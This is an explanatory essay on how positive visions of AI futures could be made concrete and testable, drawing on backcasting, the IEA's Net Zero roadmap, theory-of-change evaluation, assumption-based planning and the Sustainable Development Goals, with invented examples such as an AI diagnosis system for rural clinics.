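# Positive visions of AI futures: making them concrete enough to guide and test development

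## What a positive vision of AI is, and what would make it checkable

A positive vision of AI is a published account of a good future with advanced artificial intelligence, offered as something to aim for. Heads of AI companies, researchers, campaign groups and people on internet forums all write them. Some are a page or two long, while others tell a story year by year. Most describe cured diseases and material plenty. Many also depend on some success at alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend or, more broadly, what is good for people.

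Visions of AI differ in how much they commit anyone to. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers a typical vision of a world with "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine". Suppose that by 2045 average incomes have tripled, several cancers are curable, a third of adults have no paid work, and many people spend their evenings talking to an AI companion. People who care most about health and income would say the vision had come true, people who care most about work and human company would disagree, and nothing in Altman's sentence would settle the dispute. He does not say how to measure flourishing, what share of the population must flourish for it to be widespread, or when this should happen, so a defender can always say that the vision needs more time. A level of flourishing that is difficult to imagine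 is also difficult to describe in advance. Altman also wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life", but the word "can" makes this hard to test, because a miserable person is no counterexample if an excellent life was open to them in principle.

In the same document, Altman makes another kind of promise, one much narrower than human flourishing. He writes that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why it changes its operating principles. Anyone can save a copy of the page and check whether the text later changes without notice or explanation. If it does, OpenAI's critics and admirers will have to agree that the company broke its word. This openness is a checkable property, meaning a feature of the envisioned future, or of an AI system, that observers could agree is present or absent even if they disagree about the vision.

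### Forecasts, scenarios and visions

Visions are easy to confuse with other writing about the future. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a much-cited guide to futures studies, sorts that writing by what its user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it is wrong if something else happens. An exploratory scenario describes one of several plausible courses of events, without predicting that it will happen. A prescriptive scenario is a detailed story of events that its writers recommend. One example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, labeled "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040.

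A positive vision need not contain a story. *Crafting Sustainability Visions* (Iwaniec, 2013), a dissertation on planning for sustainable cities, defines a vision as a desirable future state, separate from the pathway that leads there. By this definition, a writer can have a vision without knowing how to reach it.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five stories about the state of AI in 2030. Unlike positive visions, these stories are not meant as goals. The office built an earlier set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They named five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted to choose the final five. The 2026 edition scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties (capability, distribution and access, security,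 adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation). "Slow Burn", for example, has a 1 for capability and a 4 for security.

The office assigns no probabilities to these scenarios and assumes no action by the UK government in any of them, because their purpose is to test such action. An official takes a draft policy, imagines that "Slow Burn" or "Take-Off" has happened, and asks whether the policy would still work. The exercise may still have been useful even if 2030 resembles none of the five scenarios. One of them, "Augmented Growth", looks rather like a positive vision, with an economic boom, many new jobs and people still overseeing most tasks. The office added it to balance risks against opportunities and does not recommend it as a goal.

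The scenarios also illustrate the difference between the two senses of alignment. At the top of the office's security scale, AI systems act as intended, stay within human control and reason in ways that people can understand. That is close to the narrow sense of alignment, doing what developers or users want. In the "Transformation Economy" scenario, the systems are generally safe, but they displace a large share of office and professional workers, and most of the profits go abroad. So a world can do well on narrow alignment and still be one that few people in Britain would choose, and positive visions are mostly about what people want beyond narrow alignment.

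### Five families of vision

A 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, maps what writers have proposed so far. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* concerns the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which its author means a world that advanced AI has dramatically reshaped. It has five clusters, which overlap and which a reader can combine:

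- **Abundance aligns incentives.** AI makes the world so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict.
- **Liberal pluralism.** Different communities pursue their own ideas of a good life inside a framework that stops anyone from imposing theirs, and people keep a right to leave.
- **Waypoint futures.** Humanity knows too little to make permanent choices about values, so it should aim for a state from which it can choose well later; "viatopia" is one name for such a state.
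- **Cosmic bargains.** Humanity strikes a deal with its AI successors and accepts a limited share of the universe in return for survival and a good life within that share.
- **Preference extrapolation.** AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then help to bring it about.

The survey separates visions that specify a destination from those that specify a "generator", a process or set of conditions that should produce good outcomes. A cosmic bargain is a destination, so it succeeds only if the parties reach the settlement. Liberal pluralism is a generator, and it can succeed even if the resulting world looks strange to anyone alive today, as long as people can still correct its course.

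Observers can check in any year whether a process vision's conditions hold, but they can't check a destination vision without milestones until the end. However, a process condition can hold on paper and make no difference in practice. In the survey's example, someone could engineer digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers, if such things are possible) so that they never want to leave their community, however badly their lives go. An inspector would find that they still had the right to leave, but none of them would use it.

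The survey's main criticism is that most visions lack a theory of transition. They describe a stable end state but skip the years in which AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for managing it are unfinished, and it is unsettled who will hold power. In the abundance cluster, for example, fighting over shares may be pointless once everyone is rich, but that gives nobody a reason to hold back just before then, when a head start might be worth a great deal. Cosmic bargains have a different problem, since humanity would need some leverage over a far more capable party. People would also need to trust the AI's promises, and if they understood its thinking well enough to do that, they could probably have built an aligned AI in the first place.

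The survey's "most" may not be reliable, because one person did the sorting. Its author also says that it draws almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy. Religious and non-Western ideas of a good future are missing. Still, other people who write or collect visions report much the same thing. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, an organiser hoped that more people would notice "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". An earlier overview, *Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder (2024), mostly left out concrete outcomes. One of them explained in reply to a comment that this was "because it's hard".

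### Why have a vision, and why people agree more easily on disasters

The survey gives three reasons to develop positive visions. First, people who have a desirable outcome in mind can reason backwards to the decisions and institutions that might produce it, which planners call backcasting. Second, avoiding disaster is not enough. Humanity could escape every obvious catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible, and "not catastrophe" covers so many futures that it gives little direction. Third, positive visions can help morale, since constant thought about catastrophe paralyses some people.

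Iwaniec cites psychological and sociological research suggesting that inspiring visions motivate people more than abstract principles do, but calls the research on whether inspiration leads to action early and inconclusive. The case for reasoning backwards from a vision does not depend on whether the vision inspires people, but it does require one detailed enough to reason from.

Agreeing on that detail is difficult because a positive vision requires choosing among goods that people rank differently. By contrast, nearly every system of values counts extinction, mass suffering and permanent loss of control as bad, so people can oppose these outcomes together without agreeing on what they want instead. One exception is "successionist" visions, which the survey sets aside and whose supporters would welcome handing the future over to AI.

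People seem to agree widely about a good future with AI when it is described in general terms. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants pictured the world they wanted to live in ten years later. Their groups kept returning to justice, human connection, democratic governance, agency and the environment. Few people would object to any of these, partly because the list does not yet rule anything out. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares parties with more specific views. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that "everything good is downstream of growth". DAIR, a research institute, wants communities to help create futures grounded in justice and free of present systems of oppression. MIRI, another institute, regards AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to halt its development or regulate it strictly. A data centre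 that raises growth over its neighbours' objections would be progress by Andreessen's standard and quite possibly a failure by DAIR's.

Some of these disagreements may be less about values than they seem. According to the survey, people's preferred visions follow largely from their answers to a few underlying questions. People who most fear that someone will use AI to commit mass murder tend to accept more concentrated power, while those who fear a permanent takeover by one group want power spread out. Whether attack or defence will take fewer resources in a world of advanced AI is, at least in principle, a factual question, so evidence could change people's minds about it, but measurement won't settle whether there are moral truths that a clever enough reasoner could find.

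### Five questions, and three kinds of claim

Applying the same five questions to each vision makes visions this different easier to compare. The questions below were written for the cases in the following sections. They are not an established standard, and the people who wrote the visions never agreed to answer them. Each question is illustrated with an invented vision, "AI will bring good medicine to everyone".

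1. **What property?** Anyone in the country can get a diagnosis within a day, free of charge, that is as accurate as a specialist's.
2. **What milestone?** A milestone is an intermediate state, with a date or a place in a sequence, that people should reach if the vision is on course. Here, half of all rural clinics use the system by 2029.
3. **What path?** The transition path is the chain of steps and assumptions said to lead from the present to the envisioned future. Regulators license the system, clinics get reliable internet connections, nurses act on the diagnoses, and patients can obtain the treatment.
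4. **What failure condition?** A failure condition is an observation, stated in advance, that would show the vision or plan is failing or should be dropped. By the end of 2031, say, deaths from treatable illness have fallen no faster in districts with the system than in similar districts without it.
5. **Who must act when it is met?** The health minister halts the expansion and publishes the figures.

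Failure conditions are rare in this literature, but two statements in the survey come close. The first is part of coherent extrapolated volition, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of preference extrapolation. The system should look for strong agreement among humanity's extrapolated wishes and, if it finds none, stop visibly instead of forcing a result. This helps only if people can detect the failure. The second comes from the survey's author, who favours liberal pluralism but would reconsider if technology that favours defence and cooperation proved impossible at the relevant level of AI capability. This is a real condition, but it has no date or measure and doesn't specify who would reconsider.

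The claims within a vision also need sorting, since one essay can contain several kinds. A dated claim has a measure and a deadline: "By the end of 2032, regulators will have approved a drug designed by AI that halts Alzheimer's disease." A conditional claim has a deadline that depends on when some event happens: "Within ten years of the first AI system that can do any remote office job, the average working week will fall to twenty hours." If the writer doesn't explain how to recognise that first system, readers may be unable to tell whether the ten years have begun, and so can't check the claim. An open claim has neither a deadline nor a starting event: "AI will free people to do what they love."

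A claim can include a number and a date and still not be worth having. A company could promise a billion users by 2028 and keep that promise in a world nobody wanted. Iwaniec argues that a target should describe a sustainable state, which relative targets such as "better than last year" or "better than our competitors" do not do. By the same reasoning, "safer than our previous model" doesn't establish whether the new model is safe.

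The nearest precedent for the five questions is Iwaniec's list of ten qualities of a good sustainability vision. "Tangible" covers clear goals with targets or thresholds, and "relevant" covers who does what in the envisioned future. "Coherent" concerns whether the goals fit together, and "plausible" concerns whether any evidence suggests they are feasible. Iwaniec found no existing method for making visions that met all ten. None of the ten requires a vision to state what observation should lead people to give it up.

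"Motivational" belongs on the list too. A vision meant to inspire people, recruit them or start an argument can do so well while failing all five questions. A vision may also serve its author. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) interprets two essays from 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as bids for authority. Altman writes that everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now, which Barkett calls "not a prediction but a moral warrant" that lets a company appear to act for humanity. Barkett's evidence is a close reading of the two essays, and it does not show whether they persuaded readers. But if this reading is even partly right, a company benefits from being vague, because outsiders cannot hold it to a future it never specified.

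## Backcasting: planning backwards from a chosen future

For about fifty years, energy planners have used backcasting to turn desirable futures into plans with dates. City planners, companies and, more recently, people concerned with AI have also adopted the method.

### From power stations to public workshops

In the mid-1970s, most official projections had US energy use rising from about 75 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) a year to between 130 and 170 by 2000. The usual plan was to build enough reactors, coal mines and oil wells to keep up. The physicist Amory Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, complained that this kind of planning moved forward "one power station at a time" with no end in view. He sketched a second path that "works backward from a strategic goal". His goal was an America running almost entirely on renewable energy by 2025. Better insulation and more efficient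 machines would hold energy use to about 95 quads in 2000 and then reduce it. Small renewable sources would spread, and cleaner ways of burning coal would fill the gap until they could take over. Lovins thought the country had to choose early, because money and infrastructure committed to the first path would gradually close off the second.

The efficiency half of the sketch held up well. By 2012, according to RMI, the institute that Lovins co-founded, the United States was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of efficiency, which was close to his curve. The other half did not hold up, as fossil fuels still supplied most American energy in 2025, although his sketch had almost eliminated them by then.

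John Robinson, a researcher in Canada, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and set it out in six steps. His *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed using it for environmental and development problems over periods of 20 to 100 years. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would mean socially, environmentally and politically, rather than produce blueprints, according to the history of the method in Quist's *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007).

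In these early studies, experts did the analysis, mainly for governments. In the early 1990s, the Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme brought companies, researchers and public interest groups into the work. It aimed to meet people's needs twenty times more efficiently, in environmental terms, by about 2040. Robinson later took a similar approach in western Canada, where he helped residents of a river basin build futures with a computer model, judge the results and change the inputs until they liked what they saw.

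### When to plan backwards

A town can forecast how many primary school places it will need in four years because the children are already alive. The council wants to build enough classrooms, not change the number of children. Forecasting suits problems like this one, where the forces that shaped the recent past will continue and the planner has to adapt to them.

Forecasting suits climate change much less well, because the trend itself is the problem. Karl Dreborg, a Swedish researcher whose 1996 paper Quist summarises, argued that forecasts rest on dominant trends and so rarely produce solutions that break them. He recommended backcasting when a problem is complex and persistent, major change is needed, current trends are part of the problem, market prices leave out some of the damage, and there is enough time for radical alternatives to develop. Mander (2008), reviewing British energy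 scenarios, also argued that climate change needs responses that move society away from long-term trends.

Forecasting and backcasting also work together. The Swedish researchers Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson suggested forecasting first, then backcasting only if the forecast falls short of the goal.

### The steps

Robinson's version has six steps, Quist's has five and the Dutch programme's had seven. The steps below roughly combine all three, with an invented town that wants to stop using landfill as the example.

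1. Fix the criteria that the future must meet. By 2050 the town sends nothing to landfill, its air is no dirtier than today, and households pay no more for rubbish collection.
2. Describe the future. Residents throw away half as much as now. The town recycles or composts two-thirds of it and burns the rest for heat.
3. Check that the description is consistent. Burning rubbish would make the air dirtier, so the planners either add filters and check the cost, or change the description.
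4. Work back to intermediate states. If a recycling plant has to open by 2040 and takes eight years to plan and build, the council has to approve it by 2032.
5. Assign actions. The council buys the land, the waste company trains its staff, and shops take back packaging.
6. Follow up. Someone keeps the participants together after they publish the plan, and checks each year whether they have done what they promised.

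In practice planners go back and forth between these steps. The fourth gives the method its name, yet it may be the least developed. Quist compared four versions and found that only two had a separate step for working backwards, and that neither named any techniques for it. In the landfill example the construction time does the work. It is less obvious how many years before a "just" society some other thing must happen, or why. (Writing down the assumption behind each such link is the job of a theory of change, another planning tool.)

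### A worked example: Net Zero by 2050

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, followed this pattern in *Net Zero by 2050* (2021). It first made the kind of comparison Höjer and Mattsson recommend. Even if countries kept every climate pledge they had made, the world would still emit about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050. The IEA therefore planned from an energy sector that emits no more carbon dioxide than it removes, in line with efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C.

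The IEA also required that the energy sector use no offsets from outside and rely only a little on removing carbon from the air, that economies keep growing, and that everyone have electricity and clean cooking by 2030. In the 2050 it then described, the world economy is more than twice as big but uses 8% less energy, renewables generate almost 90% of electricity, and fossil fuels have fallen from almost four-fifths of energy supply to slightly over one-fifth. The agency set out more than 400 milestones for getting there from 2021.

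For example, in the IEA's roadmap, cars worldwide run on electricity or fuel cells in 2050. If a new car stays on the road for about fifteen years, the last petrol and diesel cars have to be sold around 2035, which is when the roadmap ends their sale. Electric cars then have to grow from about 5% of sales to more than 60% by 2030. The IEA produced its figures with energy models, so this subtraction explains the reasoning behind the 2035 date but is not the full calculation.

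Boilers also last for many years, so the IEA wanted bans on new fossil-fuel boilers to start in 2025. The limit on solar power is how fast people can build it. Capacity has to grow twentyfold by 2050, and the IEA has annual additions reaching 630 gigawatts by 2030, four times the 2020 record. Another early milestone was for renewables to supply more energy than coal by 2026, which the climate news site Carbon Brief picked out in *IEA: Renewables should overtake coal 'within five years'*.

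Two of these milestones have come due, while the car and solar deadlines are still ahead. The IEA wrote that bans on new fossil-fuel boilers should "start being introduced globally" in 2025, but it didn't say how many countries would count. Some governments restrict these boilers and most do not, so it is debatable whether the world missed that milestone. The coal milestone is clearer, because it required coal use to fall while renewables grew. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* shows coal demand rising until a recent plateau, so renewables will overtake coal late. RMI also found that the fastest-improving clean technologies had spread much faster than in the IEA's scenarios based on existing policies, though not nearly fast enough for net zero.

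The biggest revision is to the temperature path. In a later version of the pathway, the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, warming passes 1.5°C around 2030, reaches just under 1.7°C by 2050 and falls back below 1.5°C only by 2100. The agency attributed the change to the "reality of persistently high emissions in recent years", as Carbon Brief reported in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. It kept the 2050 date for net zero but gave up on staying below 1.5°C, which the date was meant to achieve.

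Even the revised path is steep. Emissions would have to fall by 13.4% a year until 2050, halving about every five years, according to *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) by the American research institute Resources for the Future. The largest fall this century was 5%, in 2020, during the pandemic. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* that an oil and gas supply crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has since sped up the switch to electricity. But Beer (2026) notes in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that fossil fuel demand falls only slightly in four of the five futures in the IEA's newest outlook.

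The milestones worked as a warning, since anyone can see in 2026 that the world is off course for 2050. However, the IEA had no usable failure condition. It warned in 2021 that further delay would put net zero by 2050 "out of reach", but it didn't specify how much delay, or what governments should do then. Once the world had fallen behind, the agency had to decide which of its criteria to relax.

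### Do the plans change anything?

The IEA's milestones track the world's progress, not the effect of the plan. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) examined the effects of backcasting projects in the Netherlands, building on Quist's thesis, *Backcasting for a sustainable future*. The thesis followed three projects for ten years: one on new protein foods to replace meat, one on how households could eat sustainably, and one on combining several uses of land in rural areas. It concludes that such projects can lead to substantial further activity, but not automatically.

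The rural work did spread. Planners turned the Dutch programme's approach into a method for fitting farming, leisure and nature into the same countryside, and used it in several regions. Senior people in ministries and some leading companies had approved the programme's forty-year horizon and twentyfold target before individual projects began. The programme's method ended with agreements to cooperate and a research agenda to carry out. By contrast, the team behind the household project thought embedding its results in other organisations would be very difficult, and left this out of its method. Philip Vergragt, who worked on both efforts, later wrote that a shared vision is not enough to produce follow-up. Organisers also need to understand why each participant came and what each has to gain.

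This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three cases, and some of the activity might have happened without backcasting. The evaluators weren't outsiders either, since Quist had worked on the meat project and run the household one, and Vergragt was one of the thesis's supervisors.

### Two objections

The first objection is that the chosen future may be the wrong one. Lovins and the IEA both wanted a clean energy system, but they disagreed almost completely about electricity. The future Lovins wanted to avoid included mass electrification, with 15 million electric cars by 2000. He thought American transport could run on fuels such as alcohol made from farm, forestry and urban waste. In the IEA's preferred future, electricity supplies almost half of all energy use. A government that had followed Lovins's plan exactly might have built distilleries and later found that it needed charging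 points instead.

Lovins answered that the country had to choose a direction soon but could leave the details of 2025 for later. Some Dutch planners go further and work towards several visions at once to keep their options open. Lovins's answer works for early steps that suit many futures. For example, insulating houses would have been sensible under either plan. It works less well when an early step rules out the alternatives, as Lovins himself had argued big energy investments do.

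The other objection is that a numerical model can hide political choices. The IEA designed its path to be technically feasible, cheap and socially acceptable, so somebody had to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. On this path, rich countries reach net zero first, changes in behaviour such as taking fewer flights provide only about 4% of the emissions cuts, and about 5 million people lose their jobs by 2030 while new investment creates 14 million others, often in different places from the jobs lost. A parliament might have chosen differently on any of these, but to most readers they look like results of the calculation.

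Defenders can point out that the IEA called its route "a path, not necessarily the path" and examined different assumptions about bioenergy, carbon capture and behaviour. They can also argue that forecasts contain choices too. Lovins noted that official American forecasts from as late as 1972 had left out energy conservation entirely, which made new power stations look unavoidable. Neither reply addresses who sets the criteria. Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, in *Integrated Backcasting*, describe the early studies as taking a desirable future from experts and testing whether it was feasible. Involving more people, as the Dutch did, addresses the problem more directly but makes agreement harder.

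### A backcast for open AI

The workshop behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* applied participatory backcasting to open-source AI, meaning roughly AI systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them from universities and others from non-profit organisations, industry and government. After a day of talks, participants spent a second day in groups of seven to nine. The groups pictured the world in ten years' time, then proposed actions to bring it about and listed research questions. The organisers chose not to aim for consensus because they thought doing so tends to silence minority views.

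Participants imagined AI as a shared resource that the public helps to run. People would know and control how, when and where others used their data. The proposed actions covered eight areas and included publicly funded computing power and laws requiring companies to open their models, or at least let researchers examine them. Governments would also buy only AI systems that came with open data standards, documentation and environmental disclosures.

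Participants disagreed once they had to say how to reach this future. One proposal, a "safe harbor for open developers", would protect people who release open models from legal penalties, while another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harms. One group wrote that openness is "compulsory" and also that systems should be closed when this protects marginalised communities. The organisers rightly regard these tensions as a finding, because making the vision more specific exposed disagreements that words like "justice" had hidden. But a plan has to be consistent, which the workshop chose not to check. A government drafting a liability law, for example, has to decide whom to exempt. The participants were also mostly American and mostly invited, so other groups might have disagreed about other things.

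Some of the actions would be easy to check, because anyone can read a law to see whether it requires companies to open their models, or a government tender to see whether it asks for documentation. Others, such as giving communities "real decision-making power", could be checked only once someone had defined a measure. None of the published actions has a date, a place in a sequence or a named body responsible for it, so the groups described year ten without saying what should be true in year five. They could have worked this out for the purchasing rule. If every publicly funded AI system is to be open in year ten, apart from a few agreed exceptions, and government contracts run for five years, then governments have to sign the last contract for a closed system by year five.

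## Theory-of-change evaluation and the record of global goals

A plan with a date for every step can still fail if one step does not lead to the next. A government could stop buying closed AI systems in year five, as a backcast might require, and find in year ten that the public has no more say over AI than before. Evaluators of social programmes have dealt with this kind of failure for decades. They often have to report long before the final outcome could appear, so they test the steps that should lead to it.

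### Testing one link at a time

A theory of change is an explicit account of how planners expect their actions to lead to outcomes, including the assumption behind each step. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Carol Weiss (1995) argued that evaluators should find these theories and test them. She was writing about American projects that tried to improve a poor neighbourhood's schools, housing, health care and job market at once, but she explained the method with the simpler case of a programme that teaches unemployed young people a trade and habits such as punctuality so that they will find work.

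Weiss split this hope into fifteen small steps. Young people have to hear about the course, sign up, keep coming and learn something. Employers need vacancies, and they have to hire the trainees and treat them well enough to keep them. If nine in ten trainees got past each step, only about one in five would get past all fifteen. That may partly explain why, by Weiss's account, even the best programmes of this kind raised employment by only about 5 to 10%. The chain also assumes that young people are out of work because they lack skills, so even excellent teaching would make little difference in a town with no jobs.

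Take again the invented plan to put an AI diagnosis system in every rural clinic. Its theory of change might look like this:

| Link | Indicator | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics receive the system, so nurses use it | Share of patients whom nurses examine with it | Power and internet connections work on most days |
| Nurses use it, so patients get correct diagnoses | Agreement with a specialist on a sample of cases | The system is as accurate for rural patients as for the city patients in its trials |
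| Patients get correct diagnoses, so they start treatment | Share who start treatment within a week | Clinics have the medicine in stock |
| Patients start treatment, so fewer die | Deaths from treatable illness in the district | Patients come early enough for treatment to work |

Suppose that deaths have not fallen after two years. If the health minister has only that figure, she knows that something is wrong but not what. Evaluators who have followed each link might tell her that nurses use the system and its diagnoses are good, but only a third of patients start treatment because the clinics are short of medicine. She would then know to supply medicine rather than improve the AI system.

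Evaluators can sometimes stop before the last link in a causal chain. Weiss gives the example of stop-smoking programmes, whose evaluators count how many people quit rather than wait decades to see who falls ill, because earlier research has proved that quitting improves health. The same shortcut would work in the clinics if medical trials had shown that the treatment saves lives. Evaluators cannot use it to infer Altman's "widespread flourishing" from cheap AI, because nobody has established that link.

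Early results can also mislead. A welfare-to-work programme in San Diego seemed a great success after two years, when about 6% more of its participants than of a control group had jobs. At a five-year follow-up, some of the difference had faded. Weiss also admitted that nobody knew how long the neighbourhood projects would take to show results. An evaluator who finds no change therefore can't tell whether a project has failed or needs more time, unless its planners said beforehand when the change should appear.

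Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, looked at six published examples of the method and found that the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the theory. The evaluations still produced useful findings, including that some parts of programmes were unnecessary.

### When is a theory good enough to test?

*Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* (James Connell and Anne Kubisch, 1998) built on Weiss's work and proposed three criteria for a theory of change. It should be plausible, meaning that evidence and common sense suggest the activities will lead to the outcomes. It should be doable, meaning that the money, people, technology and political support will be available. And it should be testable, meaning that it is specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track its progress.

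Like backcasters, Connell and Kubisch start with the final outcome and work back to the first activities. They found that people agree fairly easily on the final outcome, because it is usually too broad to argue about, and can say what they will do first, but have the most trouble with the steps in between. When asked what they would be doing in the fifth year, people running these projects commonly answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." This was partly because there was little research on which early changes produce later ones. The middle steps were also politically harder to agree on, because they may require moving money or laying off staff, whereas everyone can support a goal like better schools. The survey of AI visions also found that the middle steps were missing.

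Connell and Kubisch also want planners to decide in advance what counts as good enough. In their school reform example, they define "smaller classes" as fewer than 15 students per adult during the main lessons. Thresholds carry a risk, known as Goodhart's law, that people will work to improve the number instead of what it stands for. But without one, a funder and a manager can both favour "collaboration" while the funder means shared staff and budgets and the manager means agencies referring clients to each other. They may discover the difference only when they have to divide the money or judge the results.

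Some programmes are too vague for any evaluation to be worthwhile. Evaluability assessment is a quick check, before a full evaluation, of whether anyone could evaluate the programme reliably and credibly. According to What Works Scotland's *Evaluability Assessment*, American evaluators developed it to avoid wasting effort on programmes too badly designed or run for anyone to realistically expect a measurable change. Rick Davies's *Planning Evaluability Assessments* (2013), a review of the practice for the British government's aid department, separates evaluability in principle from evaluability in practice. Evaluability in principle depends on whether the programme's design has clear outcomes, an unbroken chain of causes leading to them, and indicators that would give two observers the same result. Evaluability in practice depends on whether the data exist or someone can collect them. An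 assessor should also ask who wants the evaluation and whether they could use it.

These checks are cheap. The British department paid an average of about £4,000 for one done from documents alone. Davies found little systematic evidence that they improve evaluations, but he argues that even a modest improvement would cover the cost. Some organisations attach consequences to the result. The Inter-American Development Bank scores its projects and requires at least a 5 before one can go to its board for approval. Davies is wary of such cut-offs and prefers to treat a low score as a measure of how hard the evaluation will be. He also points out that a theory can be perfectly evaluable and still be wrong, so a passing score means only that the theory can be tested.

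### Who gets the credit?

Suppose the clinic plan goes well and deaths fall. If the government also built roads and raised nurses' pay in those years, the AI system may have contributed little to the decline. The cleanest test would be to install the system in randomly chosen districts and compare them with the rest, but that is often impossible. John Mayne's *Contribution Analysis* (2008) sets out a six-step procedure for such cases.

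Evaluators first decide what they want to know and how sure they need to be. They may be able to tell whether the system contributed to the fall in deaths even if they can't tell how much of the fall it caused. They then write out the theory of change, including the risks to each assumption and anything else that could explain the result. Next, they gather existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the rival explanations. They use it to assemble what Mayne calls a contribution story, an argument about what the programme added, and look for where it is weakest.

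In the fifth step, evaluators collect new evidence on those links. They might survey nurses, or compare clinics that used the system a lot with clinics that hardly used it. If deaths fell most where nurses used it most, and the roads were no better there, the story becomes more convincing. In the last step, evaluators revise the story. If they still find it weak, they go back to the fourth step.

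Mayne expects the argument to get harder further along the chain. A ministry more or less controls how many clinics get the system. It directly influences what the nurses do with it, but only indirectly influences how many patients die, because so much else affects that. Connell and Kubisch argue that the bigger the effect, the less evaluators need a perfect comparison. If deaths halved within a year of the system's arrival, few people would attribute the drop to the roads.

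The weakness of contribution analysis is that the final theory fits the evidence partly because evaluators have adjusted it to fit. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, in *What Does Quality Contribution Analysis Look Like in Practice*, regards this adjustment as a proper part of the method. Its evaluators go back and forth between theory and evidence until they have an explanation, rather than treating the first theory as a hypothesis to test. (The group also found that its own staff had used the method too little or inconsistently.) This approach is useful for understanding a programme but less helpful for deciding whether to stop one, because supporters can keep revising the theory instead of accepting that it failed.

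### Assumptions, signposts and failure conditions

A minister who wants to know when to stop has to decide beforehand what would count against the plan. A method from military planning helps with this. At the end of the Cold War, the US Army could no longer plan for one most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described an alternative that they had developed for the Army at RAND, an American research institute. It has five steps:

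1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the period of the plan.
3. Set signposts. A signpost is an observable event warning that an assumption the plan depends on is becoming false.
4. Choose shaping actions, which protect an assumption (or bring about its failure, if that would be welcome).
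5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar (2002) illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging with a Friday dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs on Friday is hedging.

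The second step is difficult because planners tend to extend current trends. For a plan that looked 25 to 30 years ahead, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine they had just woken from a 30-year sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army was now for. The questions showed what the experts thought might change. Some asked, for example, whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, which the Army's plans assumed it would be.

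The team struggled to find good signposts for that assumption. They imagined the United Nations gradually taking over as peacekeeper, but one successful UN intervention would not show that this was happening, and people could still disagree after three in the next four conflicts. Signposts for technology were clearer. If a rival demonstrated a weapon that made American long-range missiles ineffective, most observers would recognise it and could estimate how many years it would take to reach the battlefield.

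A signpost is only a warning, so planners have to add a threshold, a date, and a decision that a named person will take to turn it into a failure condition. In the clinic plan, the assumption that clinics have medicine in stock is both important and vulnerable. The signpost could be that more than a tenth of clinics run out of basic antibiotics in any three-month period. The ministry signs a contract with a second supplier as a shaping action, and arranges for district hospitals to keep a reserve as a hedge. The failure condition might then be that more than a third of clinics run out in each quarter of 2029, despite both measures. If that happens, the health minister stops buying AI systems and spends the money on medicine.

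Dewar and colleagues accepted that nobody could prove in the short term that the method prevents surprises, and proposed judging it by whether planners found it useful. In one anecdote from Dewar's book, RAND noticed in 1987 that a proposed Army doctrine took America's lead in long-range weapons for granted, and the Army rewrote it to stress keeping that lead. In another, from 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar invented the method and doesn't report any cases in which it missed something important.

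### Do concrete goals change what governments do?

The largest attempt to give a positive vision measures and deadlines is the Sustainable Development Goals, which the members of the United Nations adopted in 2015. The 17 goals, most of them due in 2030, are as broad as most visions of AI and include no poverty, good health, and peace and justice. They are divided into 169 targets, each with one or more indicators. For example, one target under the third goal, good health, is to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth to fewer than 70 for every 100,000 live births, and its indicator is the number of such deaths. The General Assembly adopted the indicators only in 2017, two years after the goals.

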